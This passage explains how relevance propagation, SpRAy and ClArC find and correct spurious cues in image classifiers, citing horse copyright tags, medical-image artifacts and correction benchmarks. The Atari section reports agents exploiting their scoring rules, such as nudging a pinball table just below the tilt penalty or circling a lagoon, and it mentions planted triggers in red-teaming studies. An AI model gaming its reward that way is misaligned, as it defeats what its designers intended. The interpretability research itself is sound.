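The z⁺-rule can be unreliable for such predictions even though the theorem does not cover them. Consider y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, where the output is 2. The z⁺-rule gives x₁ a relevance of 0.5, which suggests that x₁ supports the output. Yet raising x₁ from 1 to 2 lowers the output to 1. The rule ignores the negative path from x₁ to the output, which here is stronger than the positive one.

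Bilodeau and colleagues also tested several methods on networks they had trained on five tables of data and three image collections. SHAP and integrated gradients, which both satisfy the theorem's conditions, were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and some other local methods did better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to chance. For such questions, the researchers recommend changing the inputs and running the model many times. They calculate that, if the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 percent of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach is only practical once someone has a short list of features to test.

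## How did the method find classifiers that were right for the wrong reason?

Heatmaps can also reveal faults in a classifier by showing that a correct answer came from something other than the object in the picture. The best-known case involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Researchers used it for years to test how well classifiers recognize 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and aeroplanes.

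### The horse photographs

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC. One was a deep network trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then further on PASCAL VOC. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, a more elaborate version of a bag-of-words model. It describes small patches of an image, records how they differ from a set of learned prototypes, and passes the resulting numbers to a linear SVM.

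The researchers measured performance by average precision, which is 100 percent when a classifier ranks every picture of an object above every picture without it. Averaged over the 20 classes, the network scored 72.12 percent and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99 percent. The gap was wider for sheep, at 74.04 against 49.58 percent, but the two were almost level for horses, at 81.60 and 80.45 percent.

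In the heatmaps for horse images, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. These images came from the same online collection of horse pictures. The tag appeared in both the training and test images, so relying on it raised a classifier's test score.

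Two tests confirmed what the heatmaps suggested. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse in it, but detected one after they pasted in the tag. These tests are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they change only the tag.

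The tag can't explain the whole score for horses, since four fifths of the horse pictures didn't have one. Many of the untagged pictures showed riding competitions, where the classifier relied on the hurdles. For boats, it relied on the water. It labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane", and boats that hid part of the water received negative relevance.

Bach and colleagues measured this dependence on surroundings using the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. They divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. The Fisher vector classifier generally had the higher ratio, especially for boats and aeroplanes.

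Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the classifier's design. The classifier stores a separate description for each of several areas of the image, so it can easily learn a cue that always appears in the same corner. The network had also been trained on the much larger ImageNet, which includes zebras and a type of horse. The comparison therefore doesn't show that deep networks are immune to such cues, and this network turned out to rely on a different one.

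### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Psychologists named the Clever Hans phenomenon after him, and Lapuschkin and colleagues use the term for classifiers that reach correct answers by relying on a spurious cue. Such a classifier is likely to fail outside the benchmark when the cue is absent.

### Sorting heatmaps by machine

People had to look at individual heatmaps to find the tag, which takes too long for a large dataset. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), from the same 2019 paper, groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to inspect a few groups.

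1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size by adding up the relevance in each cell of a grid. The researchers used 20 × 20 cells, but grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. For n images, the number of these neighbours is log(n).
4. Write the graph as a matrix, L = D − W. W has a 1 for each pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 elsewhere, and D lists each heatmap's number of links along its diagonal.
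5. Compute the eigenvalues of L, the numbers λ for which Lv = λv has a solution v other than zero. Sort them by size and look for a sudden jump, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests how many groups there are.
6. Use the eigenvectors v to assign each heatmap to a group, and show the groups to a person, who judges whether each strategy is valid.

Suppose two of four heatmaps highlight a corner and the other two highlight an animal. If links exist only within each pair, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each separate group. Groups in real data are usually connected to some extent, so suppose a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups.

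Researchers can also use the second eigenvalue to choose which classes to inspect first, because a low value means that the heatmaps nearly fall into separate groups. To compare classes with different numbers of images, Lapuschkin and colleagues rescale L. Among the Fisher vector classifier's 20 classes, "horse" had the lowest second eigenvalue, followed by "boat".

SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies to recognize horses: looking for a horse with its rider, for hurdles and other parts of the riding scene, for a tag in upright pictures, and for a tag in wide pictures. SpRAy found only one connected group in the photographs themselves, and only one in the network's heatmaps. The separate groups therefore reflected how the Fisher vector classifier made its decisions.

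The tag probably produced two groups because resizing portrait and landscape images to the same shape puts it in different places. SpRAy compares where relevance lies, so it could miss a cue that appears in a different place in every image.

### The borders of aeroplane pictures

SpRAy also found a spurious cue in the deep network, which people had missed when they looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its edges. In pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. One group of heatmaps had strong relevance along the top and bottom borders, which suggested that the network had learned to use the padding as a sign of an aeroplane.

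Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by making the images square in other ways, such as mirroring them, cropping them, or padding them with a single colour or random noise. On average, every alternative lowered the "aeroplane" score for pictures of aeroplanes, and noise lowered it most. In pictures without an aeroplane, adding strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score. The effect was stronger with strips above and below the picture than at the sides, which fits the way people photograph aeroplanes against the sky.

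Still, most of the network's relevance for this class lay on the aeroplanes rather than the borders, and in the noise test the heatmap of the original picture area stayed almost the same. SpRAy had found a secondary cue that could cause false alarms if, for example, someone pointed a camera at an empty sky.

### Strategies in Atari games

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined networks that had learned to play Atari games. The networks receive the last four frames of the game and estimate the long-term reward of each action. LRP divides the score of the chosen action among the pixels.

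In Video Pinball, LRP assigned no relevance to the flippers, the levers that hit the ball, for a network that played better than humans. The corresponding scenes showed that the network instead nudged the table, gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting it. It moved the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then bounced it through a passage on the left for as long as possible. SpRAy separated these phases in a recording of about 95 seconds, of which the first took about 30 percent and the second about 50 percent.

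In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks. To see when networks learn this strategy, the researchers saved each of six networks at 200 points during training. They divided an object's share of the relevance by its share of the screen, so an object with 5 percent of the relevance and 1 percent of the screen would score 5.

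The ball became relevant first, and the paddle soon afterwards. Relevance began to shift to the tunnel after about 40 stages and levelled off at around stage 80. Sensitivity analysis of the same networks showed no response to the tunnel. Even a fully trained network could get stuck after losing a ball late in the game, because it kept moving the paddle to the right instead of launching a new ball. Only an occasional random action restarted the game.

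The pinball strategy differs from the horse tag because the network did maximize the score its designers had specified. In their discussion of the horse tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues mention another agent that exploited its scoring rule by repeatedly circling a lagoon to hit the same three targets. They describe such cases as concrete AI safety problems. In Video Pinball, the nudging was visible on the screen, so the heatmaps were mainly useful for suggesting that the flippers played no part. Even this is uncertain, because the researchers used the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, under which a flipper that only lowered the score would also have looked irrelevant.

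### Models that learn without labels

Many current systems start from a model that has learned general features from images without task labels. Developers then train small classifiers on these features, so one flaw in the original model can affect many applications. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) looked for such flaws.

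These models have no class score to explain, so the researchers explained why a model treats two images as similar. The model turns each image into a list of activations, and the similarity is the sum of the products of matching activations. Their method, BiLRP, applies LRP to each activation and multiplies the results for the two images. For example, if an activation is 2 in one image and 3 in the other, it adds 6 to the similarity. If LRP attributes 1.5 of the 2 and 2 of the 3 to text in the images, BiLRP attributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 of the 6 to the pair of texts.

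In the first case, Kauffmann and colleagues used features from PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, to train a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They combined 2,597 older scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 scans from a GitHub collection that included all the COVID-19 cases. The classifier reached 88.6 percent accuracy, with both classes weighted equally. On the GitHub scans alone, it reached 75.2 percent and wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 percent of the negative scans.

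BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar because both contained written annotations. Negative scans from GitHub can also contain text, which would explain the false alarms. But the test set had only 25 of these negative scans, so the 40 percent is about 10 images.

The researchers then examined three general image models, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. CLIP relied on a logo when comparing garbage trucks, and all three models responded more to people holding or standing near fish than to the fish themselves. The researchers also examined programs that detect manufacturing defects by comparing a product photo with photos of good products. One, D2Neighbors, relied partly on fine pixel noise in the background.

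Performance fell when the cue no longer helped:

| Model and task | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | Logo added to every image | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, fish | Only images with people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, fish | Only images with people | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary supervised model, fish | Only images with people | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| D2Neighbors, defects | Smoother image resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 |
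| PatchCore, defects | Smoother image resizing | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The figures for defects are F1 scores, which combine the proportion of defects found with the proportion of alarms that are correct. The smoother resizing improved the images, but it removed the noise that D2Neighbors used. As a result, D2Neighbors missed 26 percent of defects, up from 4 percent.

For the fish, the supervised model also lost 2 percentage points, so the pictures with people may simply be harder. Barlow Twins lost clearly more, 7.5 points, but CLIP lost only 2.7, so CLIP's reliance on people in these images had little measurable effect on its performance.

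Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these cues come less from the data than from how the models learn. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so written text and faces are useful to it. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them. Their explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different images, so comparing it with the other two can't fully separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

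### Recent medical cases

Medical datasets are often small and combine images from several sources, which makes spurious cues more likely. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes Clever Hans classifiers as common in safety-critical medical tasks.

Preparing medical images can also introduce cues. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) attributes such cues to a routine step that removes the skull from brain scans before classification. As with the aeroplane borders, the researchers' own processing added the cue to the images.

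*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) looks for Clever Hans effects in clinical speech datasets and notes that such datasets are rarely audited systematically. It also describes an earlier experiment by Haynes and colleagues, in which some COVID-19 classifiers performed just as well when the researchers covered the lungs in the X-rays. That test needed no heatmap, but the researchers had to have an idea beforehand of where the real evidence should be.

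### What a person still has to recognize

LRP and SpRAy can show that a classifier relies on a corner of the image, but a person has to recognize what is there and decide whether it is a legitimate clue. A copyright tag is easy to judge, but hurdles are harder because they do make a horse more likely. A medical image may require a specialist.

A cue that overlaps the object is harder to notice. The Fisher vector classifier identified sheep mainly by the texture of their wool and ignored their shape. Because the wool is inside the box around the sheep, the measure of context did not reveal this. A heatmap shows where the relevance lies but not whether it comes from colour, texture or shape.

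Kauffmann and colleagues partly solved this problem for the defect detector by dividing relevance among coarse and fine patterns as well as pixels. This revealed that the detector relied on fine noise, which the ordinary heatmap had shown only as faint relevance in the background. Explanations based on learned concepts are a more general attempt to show what a model responds to.

### How often do people find a hidden cue?

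The published cases show that LRP can uncover spurious cues, but not how many it misses. A manual search of the heatmaps missed the aeroplane borders, and nobody knows how many other cues the two PASCAL VOC classifiers used. To estimate a detection rate, researchers have to plant cues themselves and count how many of them people find.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran experiments of this kind on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue only if adding it to other images changed more than 85 percent of the predictions to that class. They compared these models with normal ones, for which the figure was below 10 percent.

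The researchers tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. But the heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the model didn't use it.

The dog photographs show how serious these false alarms were. The researchers used the similarity index SSIM to compare each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. Depending on the method, the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and between 0.73 and 0.81 for normal models. With plain gradients, it was slightly higher for the normal model. The blurred background had the opposite problem, because none of the methods reliably revealed it.

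They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a model with a spurious cue, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not the participants had been warned about possible cues. The heatmaps made people less confident in the model but didn't lead them to reject it. Only a test of named concepts did, with a median of 2, and only when participants had been warned.

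*Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarked images, also raises the problem of false alarms. It concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not how informative it is for the task. This is another reason to remove or paste in a suspected cue before concluding that the classifier relies on it, as the researchers did with the horse tag.

Other evidence on detection is mixed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations of models with and without a hidden cue, and argues that some methods may be effective even when the user doesn't know the cue. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tests whether attribution methods can rediscover planted triggers that make a network give a wrong answer. It notes that attribution methods often struggled to beat trivial baselines in earlier tests.

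Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, and their participants did not see heatmaps grouped by SpRAy. Grouping could help because SpRAy processes the whole dataset, including the images with the cue, even if nobody knows which ones they are. But grouping can't prevent false alarms in the heatmaps themselves, and a person may still overlook what is odd about a group.

A fair test of SpRAy would show people the groups of heatmaps it produces for models with and without planted cues, then count the cues they find and their false alarms. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) is a partial precedent. Its entrants had to produce pictures or captions that would help crowd workers identify 12 planted triggers.

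## Can a spurious strategy be removed from a trained model?

The most direct way to deal with a spurious cue is to delete the training images that contain it and retrain the network. But retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, and the deleted images also contain useful information. Anders, Weber and colleagues proposed correcting the trained network instead in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). Their family of methods, class artifact compensation (ClArC), appeared in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2022. ClArC needs some images with the cue and some without it, which a person can pick out from the groups that SpRAy finds.

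### A cue as a direction

Some cues, such as a copyright tag, always occupy the same patch of pixels, while others, such as a shirt collar, look different in every photograph. ClArC can describe a cue that varies in this way by its effect on a hidden layer. The activations of a layer with m neurons are a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. If the cue shifts these points in roughly the same direction in every image, that direction can represent it.

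A direction of this kind is called a concept activation vector (CAV). Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to test whether a network responds to a concept that a person has named, such as stripes. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with and without the concept, and used the classifier's weights as the vector. Their test, TCAV, measures the fraction of images for which a small step along the vector would raise the score of a class. A fraction of one half means that the concept has no consistent effect.

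### Adding the cue everywhere, or taking it out

Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) fine-tunes the model, training it briefly with the cue spread across all classes so that the cue no longer predicts any one of them. During this extra training, the method picks images at random and shifts their activations along the vector, as if the images contained the cue. The layers below the shift stay fixed so that the vector still represents the cue, while the layers above learn to rely on other features.

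Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) needs no further training of the network. It suppresses the cue each time the network runs. Let h be the activations for an image, v the concept activation vector scaled to length 1, and z the average activations of images without the cue. The corrected activations are

h′ = h − v(v·(h − z))

For example, take v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (5, 5) and z = (1, 2).

1. The difference h − z is (4, 3).
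2. Its component along v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8.
3. Subtracting 4.8v = (2.88, 3.84) from h gives h′ = (2.12, 1.16).

The component along v falls from 7 in h to 0.6 × 2.12 + 0.8 × 1.16 = 2.2 in h′, the same as in z. The components perpendicular to v don't change.

The correction can also be merged into the weights of the next layer. If a neuron there copies the first activation, its weights are (1, 0). Changing them to (0.64, −0.48) and adding a bias of 1.32 gives 2.12 without a separate correction step.

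P-ClArC assumes that every other concept lies at right angles to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. If it holds, images without the cue all have about the same component along v, and the projection hardly affects them. Because P-ClArC doesn't let the network learn a better strategy, Anders and colleagues don't expect it to improve performance on new data, but it gives a fairer estimate of how well the network does without the cue.

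### What the first experiments showed

Anders and colleagues first tested A-ClArC on handwritten digits. They coloured 20 percent of the training images of one digit and left all the others white. The resulting networks were about 99 percent accurate on test images with the same proportion of colour. When every test image was coloured, the accuracy of some networks fell to 10 percent, because they identified the digit by colour alone. After fine-tuning with colour in 20 percent of the images of every digit, all the networks did almost as well on the coloured images as on the ordinary ones.

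The results on ImageNet photographs were more mixed. The researchers fine-tuned VGG-16 on 100 classes, pasting a cue into images of all classes, and compared it with a network fine-tuned on unchanged images. When they pasted the outlines of puzzle pieces into every test image, the comparison network's accuracy fell sharply, while the corrected network reached about 50 percent. A-ClArC also clearly helped with a watermark in Chinese characters from the class "carton". A watermark on pictures of garbage trucks hardly affected either network, so the correction made little difference there. The puzzle result is hard to judge because the outlines are the only sign of the class in many pictures of jigsaw puzzles.

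The best layer for removing a cue depends on the cue. When Anders and colleagues applied A-ClArC to activations, it worked best at the input for the puzzle outlines and at a deep layer for the heads of shop mannequins, a cue for the class "stole".

They tested P-ClArC on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images in which colourful band-aids appear only next to harmless moles. A network that treats a band-aid as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer. Their network gave the correct class an average probability of 0.97. Adding the band-aid vector to the activations at an intermediate layer lowered the average to 0.30, and P-ClArC raised it back to 0.96.

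That recovery is limited evidence that v represents band-aids, because the projection removes anything added along v, whatever v represents. Anders and colleagues therefore used LRP to explain the component along v and see which parts of an image v responds to. At a deeper layer, the heatmaps marked the band-aids precisely, and the correction shifted relevance from them to the moles. At the intermediate layer, the heatmaps were blurrier, and the moles themselves sometimes lost relevance.

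The correction was less precise on Adience, a collection of face photographs. The network had learned to associate shirt collars with men. Few women in the collection wore collars, so the researchers computed the vector from pictures of men only. The vector also responded to uncovered ears, and in pictures of women it responded to a pearl necklace and long hair as if they were collars. P-ClArC corrected some errors but introduced more, so overall accuracy fell.

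### When the vector points the wrong way

A linear classifier can detect a cue perfectly even when its weights do not point in the direction in which the cue shifts the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Navigating Neural Space* that this happens because the classifier also uses unrelated activity to cancel noise, as models do with suppressor variables.

Suppose one neuron's activation is the cue plus noise, and another's is the same noise alone. The best classifier for detecting the cue has weights (1, −1), but the cue's direction is (1, 0) because it changes only the first neuron.

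With those weights, P-ClArC changes the cue's effect on the two neurons' activations from a shift of (1, 0) to a shift of (0.5, 0.5). If the next layer adds the two activations, the cue still raises the sum by 1, so the correction has not reduced the cue's effect on that sum. TCAV would also fail here, because a step along (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged, which wrongly suggests that the network ignores the cue.

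Pahde and colleagues instead measure how each neuron's activation varies with the presence of the cue. With two sets of images, this means subtracting the average activations without the cue from the average activations with it. They call the result a pattern-based vector. In the example, the noise averages out and leaves the correct direction, (1, 0).

They tested such vectors by adding a timestamp to 1 percent of the melanoma pictures in ISIC 2019. They then corrected ResNet-18 with a later ClArC method that penalizes use of the vector. With the timestamp on every test image, the uncorrected network was 54 percent accurate. Using classifier weights as the vector raised this to at most 60 percent, and the pattern-based vector raised it to 73 percent. But the pattern-based vector also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84 to 76 percent, while the others kept it at 82 percent or more. For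 a brightness cue in hand X-rays, one set of classifier weights reached 74 percent on the same type of network, against 67 percent for the pattern-based vector.

Classifier weights are still the better choice for deciding whether an image contains the cue, because the classifier learns to make exactly that distinction.

### Penalizing use of the cue

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, developed the penalty used in that test. Their method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), fine-tunes the network with an extra cost for responding to the cue:

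penalty = (g·v)²

Here g contains the slopes of the output with respect to the activations in the chosen layer. If the layer has two activations and the output equals the first, then g = (1, 0). With v = (0.6, 0.8), the penalty is 0.36. Training lowers the penalty by making g closer to perpendicular to v.

The penalty can apply to a single class. A camera's timestamp shouldn't help a network recognize a tench, a kind of fish, but similar digits are useful for recognizing a digital clock. When Dreyer and colleagues applied the penalty only to "tench", accuracy on classes such as "digital clock" stayed the same. A-ClArC and P-ClArC, which can't target one class, lowered accuracy on those classes.

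They compared these methods with Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), an older method that penalizes the gradients of the model's output with respect to pixels inside a marked region. The table gives percent accuracy, first on clean images and then on images with the cue. The cues were a hidden message in the skin images, collars in photographs used to predict hair colour, and increased brightness in the hand X-rays.

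| Method | Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | Hair colour, VGG-16 | Bone age, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.2 / 62.9 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 |
| RRR | 83.1 / 68.7 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 78.8 / 49.8 |
| P-ClArC | 19.7 / 29.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 |
| A-ClArC | 77.7 / 72.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.7 / 75.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 | 78.8 / 77.7 |

RRR can't isolate a change in brightness, because the marked region has to cover the whole image. P-ClArC worked almost as well as RR-ClArC on the X-rays but ruined the other two networks. RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the cue in all twelve combinations of task and network, tying with P-ClArC in one. However, it lowered accuracy on the clean skin images in the table by 5.5 points. RR-ClArC lengthened VGG-16's training by about 20 percent, while RRR lengthened it by 73 percent.

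Anders and colleagues warned that penalizing a network's explanations does not necessarily change which features it uses, because a network can be altered to produce almost any heatmap. Accuracy on images with the cue is therefore better evidence that a correction worked than a low penalty is.

### Damage to images without the cue

P-ClArC damages clean images when legitimate features have a component along v. In the earlier example, suppose an image without the cue has activations (4, 2). Its component along v is 4, above the clean average of 2.2, so P-ClArC lowers it to 2.2, which changes the activations to (2.92, 0.56). If the class score is the first activation, it falls by more than a quarter even though there was no cue to remove.

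*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a horse detector in which suppressing the hurdle feature can also suppress stripes, which the network needs to tell zebras from horses.

They tested this on artificial pictures of two kinds of bird. They inserted a green box into a third of the training pictures of one kind and changed the labels of those pictures to the other kind. The trained ResNet-18 was 98.8 percent accurate on clean pictures but only 12.1 percent accurate on pictures with the box. P-ClArC raised accuracy on pictures with the box to 100 percent but lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 40.1 percent. Birds of the second kind also activated the box's vector, so removing that vector made them look like the first kind to the model.

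A poor estimate of the vector was probably not the main cause. Bareeva and colleagues computed it from pairs of pictures with and without the box, and its average cosine similarity to the actual change in activations was 0.82, where 1 means the same direction. The vector from classifier weights had a similarity of 0.10.

Their remedy, reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), applies the projection only under certain conditions, such as when a detector finds the cue, when the network predicts a class associated with it, or both. With the detector, ResNet-18 was 97.6 percent accurate on clean bird pictures and 97.0 percent on pictures with the box. On VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, R-ClArC preserved most or all of the accuracy on clean pictures but did not fix the errors caused by the box.

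The next table gives accuracy in percent on ISIC 2019, where Bareeva and colleagues corrected for band-aids, skin markers and light reflections. Here, R-ClArC required both the detector and the predicted class to match. They made the manipulated images by adding a reflection to every picture.

| Network | Images | No correction | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
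| ResNet-18 | Manipulated | 50.1 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16 | Clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| VGG-16 | Manipulated | 20.1 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Manipulated | 57.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

R-ClArC prevented nearly all the loss of accuracy on clean images but recovered little accuracy on manipulated ones. It applies its correction only when certain conditions are met, and these can fail to trigger when an image contains the cue. This explains why P-ClArC did much better than R-ClArC on manipulated images with VGG-16.

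### Cues with more than one direction

One vector may not capture a cue that looks different from image to image. Suppose a cue raises one neuron by 1 in half the images and another neuron by 1 in the other half. Projecting out the average direction, which lies halfway between the two, turns a shift of (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), so part of the cue remains. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing a single direction doesn't always eliminate a cue's relevance.

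P-ClArC can remove several directions at once, but removing each one may also remove useful information. In a version of the bird pictures with ten classes and ten cues, removing all ten directions lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3 to 3.6 percent, which is worse than guessing.

Another approach divides a layer's activations into groups of directions, called subspaces, and uses LRP to calculate how much relevance passes through each. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) proposes correcting the class score by subtracting the relevance of the subspace that contains the cue. In a test with a watermark in Chinese characters, one subspace separated affected from unaffected images well, but it also held some legitimate evidence, especially against the class.

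### Repeated correction of medical images

A network may use several cues, so one correction is often not enough. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) organizes the work as a cycle of finding a cue, locating it in the images, correcting the network and testing it again. In the second step, an LRP heatmap of the component along v shows where the cue is. A program can then cut out the cue, such as a band-aid, and paste it into other images to test the network.

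They used RRR to correct VGG-16 on ISIC 2019 for skin markers, band-aids and rulers, one after another, keeping the earlier penalties in place so that the network didn't relearn the old cues. The share of relevance on band-aids fell from 45.5 to 15.7 percent. Accuracy on images with a pasted band-aid rose only from 71.5 to 74.5 percent, while accuracy on the original images stayed at about 80 percent.

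In another experiment, Pahde and colleagues added the words "Clever Hans" to some skin images of one class. On images with the words, A-ClArC raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 30.2 to 79.4 percent, but the share of relevance on the words also rose slightly, from 63.9 to 65.6 percent. They suggest that A-ClArC encourages new strategies without directly penalizing the old one. Another possible reason is that the fine-tuning changed only the last layers, and some LRP rules barely respond to changes there. The relevance left on a cue is therefore an unreliable measure of whether a correction worked.

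VGG-16's reliance on the same words was harder to remove. Accuracy on images with the words was 19.1 percent before correction and 32.4 percent after RRR, and no other method raised it above 21 percent. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the cue was too strong to correct by fine-tuning the last layer alone.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the cycle to make labelling easier. A person or program computes a vector from a few images known to contain the cue, then uses it to score every unlabelled image and help find more examples. These examples give a better vector, which is used to locate the cue within each image.

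### Cues that nobody has found

ClArC can correct only for cues that someone has identified, and SpRAy can miss some. Hand X-rays contain a lead "L" that marks the left side. Because a program had scaled all hands to a similar size, the letter appeared larger in X-rays of younger children, and a network used its size to estimate their age. SpRAy did not reveal this cue, but Pahde and colleagues found it with CRP, which shows what individual neurons respond to. In the experiment with coloured digits, SpRAy also did not reveal the colour cue in the network trained with coloured eights, although that network often mistook other coloured digits for an eight.

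In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) weaken parts of a network before anyone has identified a spurious cue. Their method keeps the features behind predictions that people have checked and prunes those that play no part in them. Removing a neuron that is inactive on every checked image changes none of those predictions. The neuron might respond only to an unknown watermark, but it might also respond to a rare symptom absent from the checked images. Pruning is therefore safest when the checked images cover the cases that the network will meet in use.

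### Is retraining better?

Retraining from scratch on balanced data, in which the cue is equally common in every class, would be a natural benchmark for these methods. The main experiments compare corrected networks only with uncorrected ones and with each other, so they don't show whether retraining would work better.

The coloured digits come closest to such a comparison, because colour was equally common in every class of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this data almost completely removed the effect of the cue without retraining from scratch. Balancing the data was easy because a program can colour a digit realistically. Adding collars to photographs is much harder, which is one reason to work with activations instead. Image generation may make balancing easier, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) takes this approach.

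Balancing also requires someone to know the cue and label it. Dreyer and colleagues note that cleaning a dataset either shrinks it or takes an impractical amount of work. According to research cited by Bareeva and colleagues, retraining can make the problem worse, because a network that loses one shortcut may rely more on another that nobody has labelled.

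## What do the neurons inside the network stand for?

In a heatmap for a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the relevance is strongest on the bird's head, around the black eye and a red stripe. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show that such a heatmap doesn't reveal whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape or both.

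The ambiguity arises because an ordinary heatmap adds up the relevance that reaches each pixel through every neuron. Many hidden neurons respond to recognizable patterns, or concepts, such as fur or eyes. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which the same paper introduced, splits the heatmap according to which neurons the relevance passed through.

### A heatmap for one concept

In an image network, CRP usually works with channels. A channel is the set of neurons in a layer that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image.

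1. Choose a class and pass its score back to a hidden layer, as in ordinary LRP.
2. Add up the relevance within each channel and rank the channels.
3. Keep the relevance of one channel, or a few, and set the rest of the layer to zero.
4. Continue the backward pass to the pixels.

This is the filtering that Montavon and colleagues had proposed, applied to channels. The values in the resulting heatmap add up to the relevance of the chosen channel, as long as the rules used in the layers below it conserve relevance.

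For the flicker, CRP traced one channel to red spots on the head, another to the black eye, and two more to the dots on the bird's body. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature, although the ordinary heatmap had drawn attention to the head.

Researchers can also set the filter in several layers at once to see how the network builds a concept from simpler ones. In a picture of a bee-eater, a channel for "animal on branch" passed much of its relevance to lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. People chose these names after looking at example pictures, so the names are interpretations.

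CRP uses the same propagation rules as LRP, so it has the same weaknesses. Sixt and colleagues found that rules favouring positive contributions preserve differences between regions better than differences within them. A CRP heatmap may therefore show the location of a channel's evidence more reliably than its fine detail.

### Examples chosen by relevance

To find out what a channel responds to, researchers usually collect the pictures that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect those in which the channel is most relevant to a prediction, a method they call relevance maximization.

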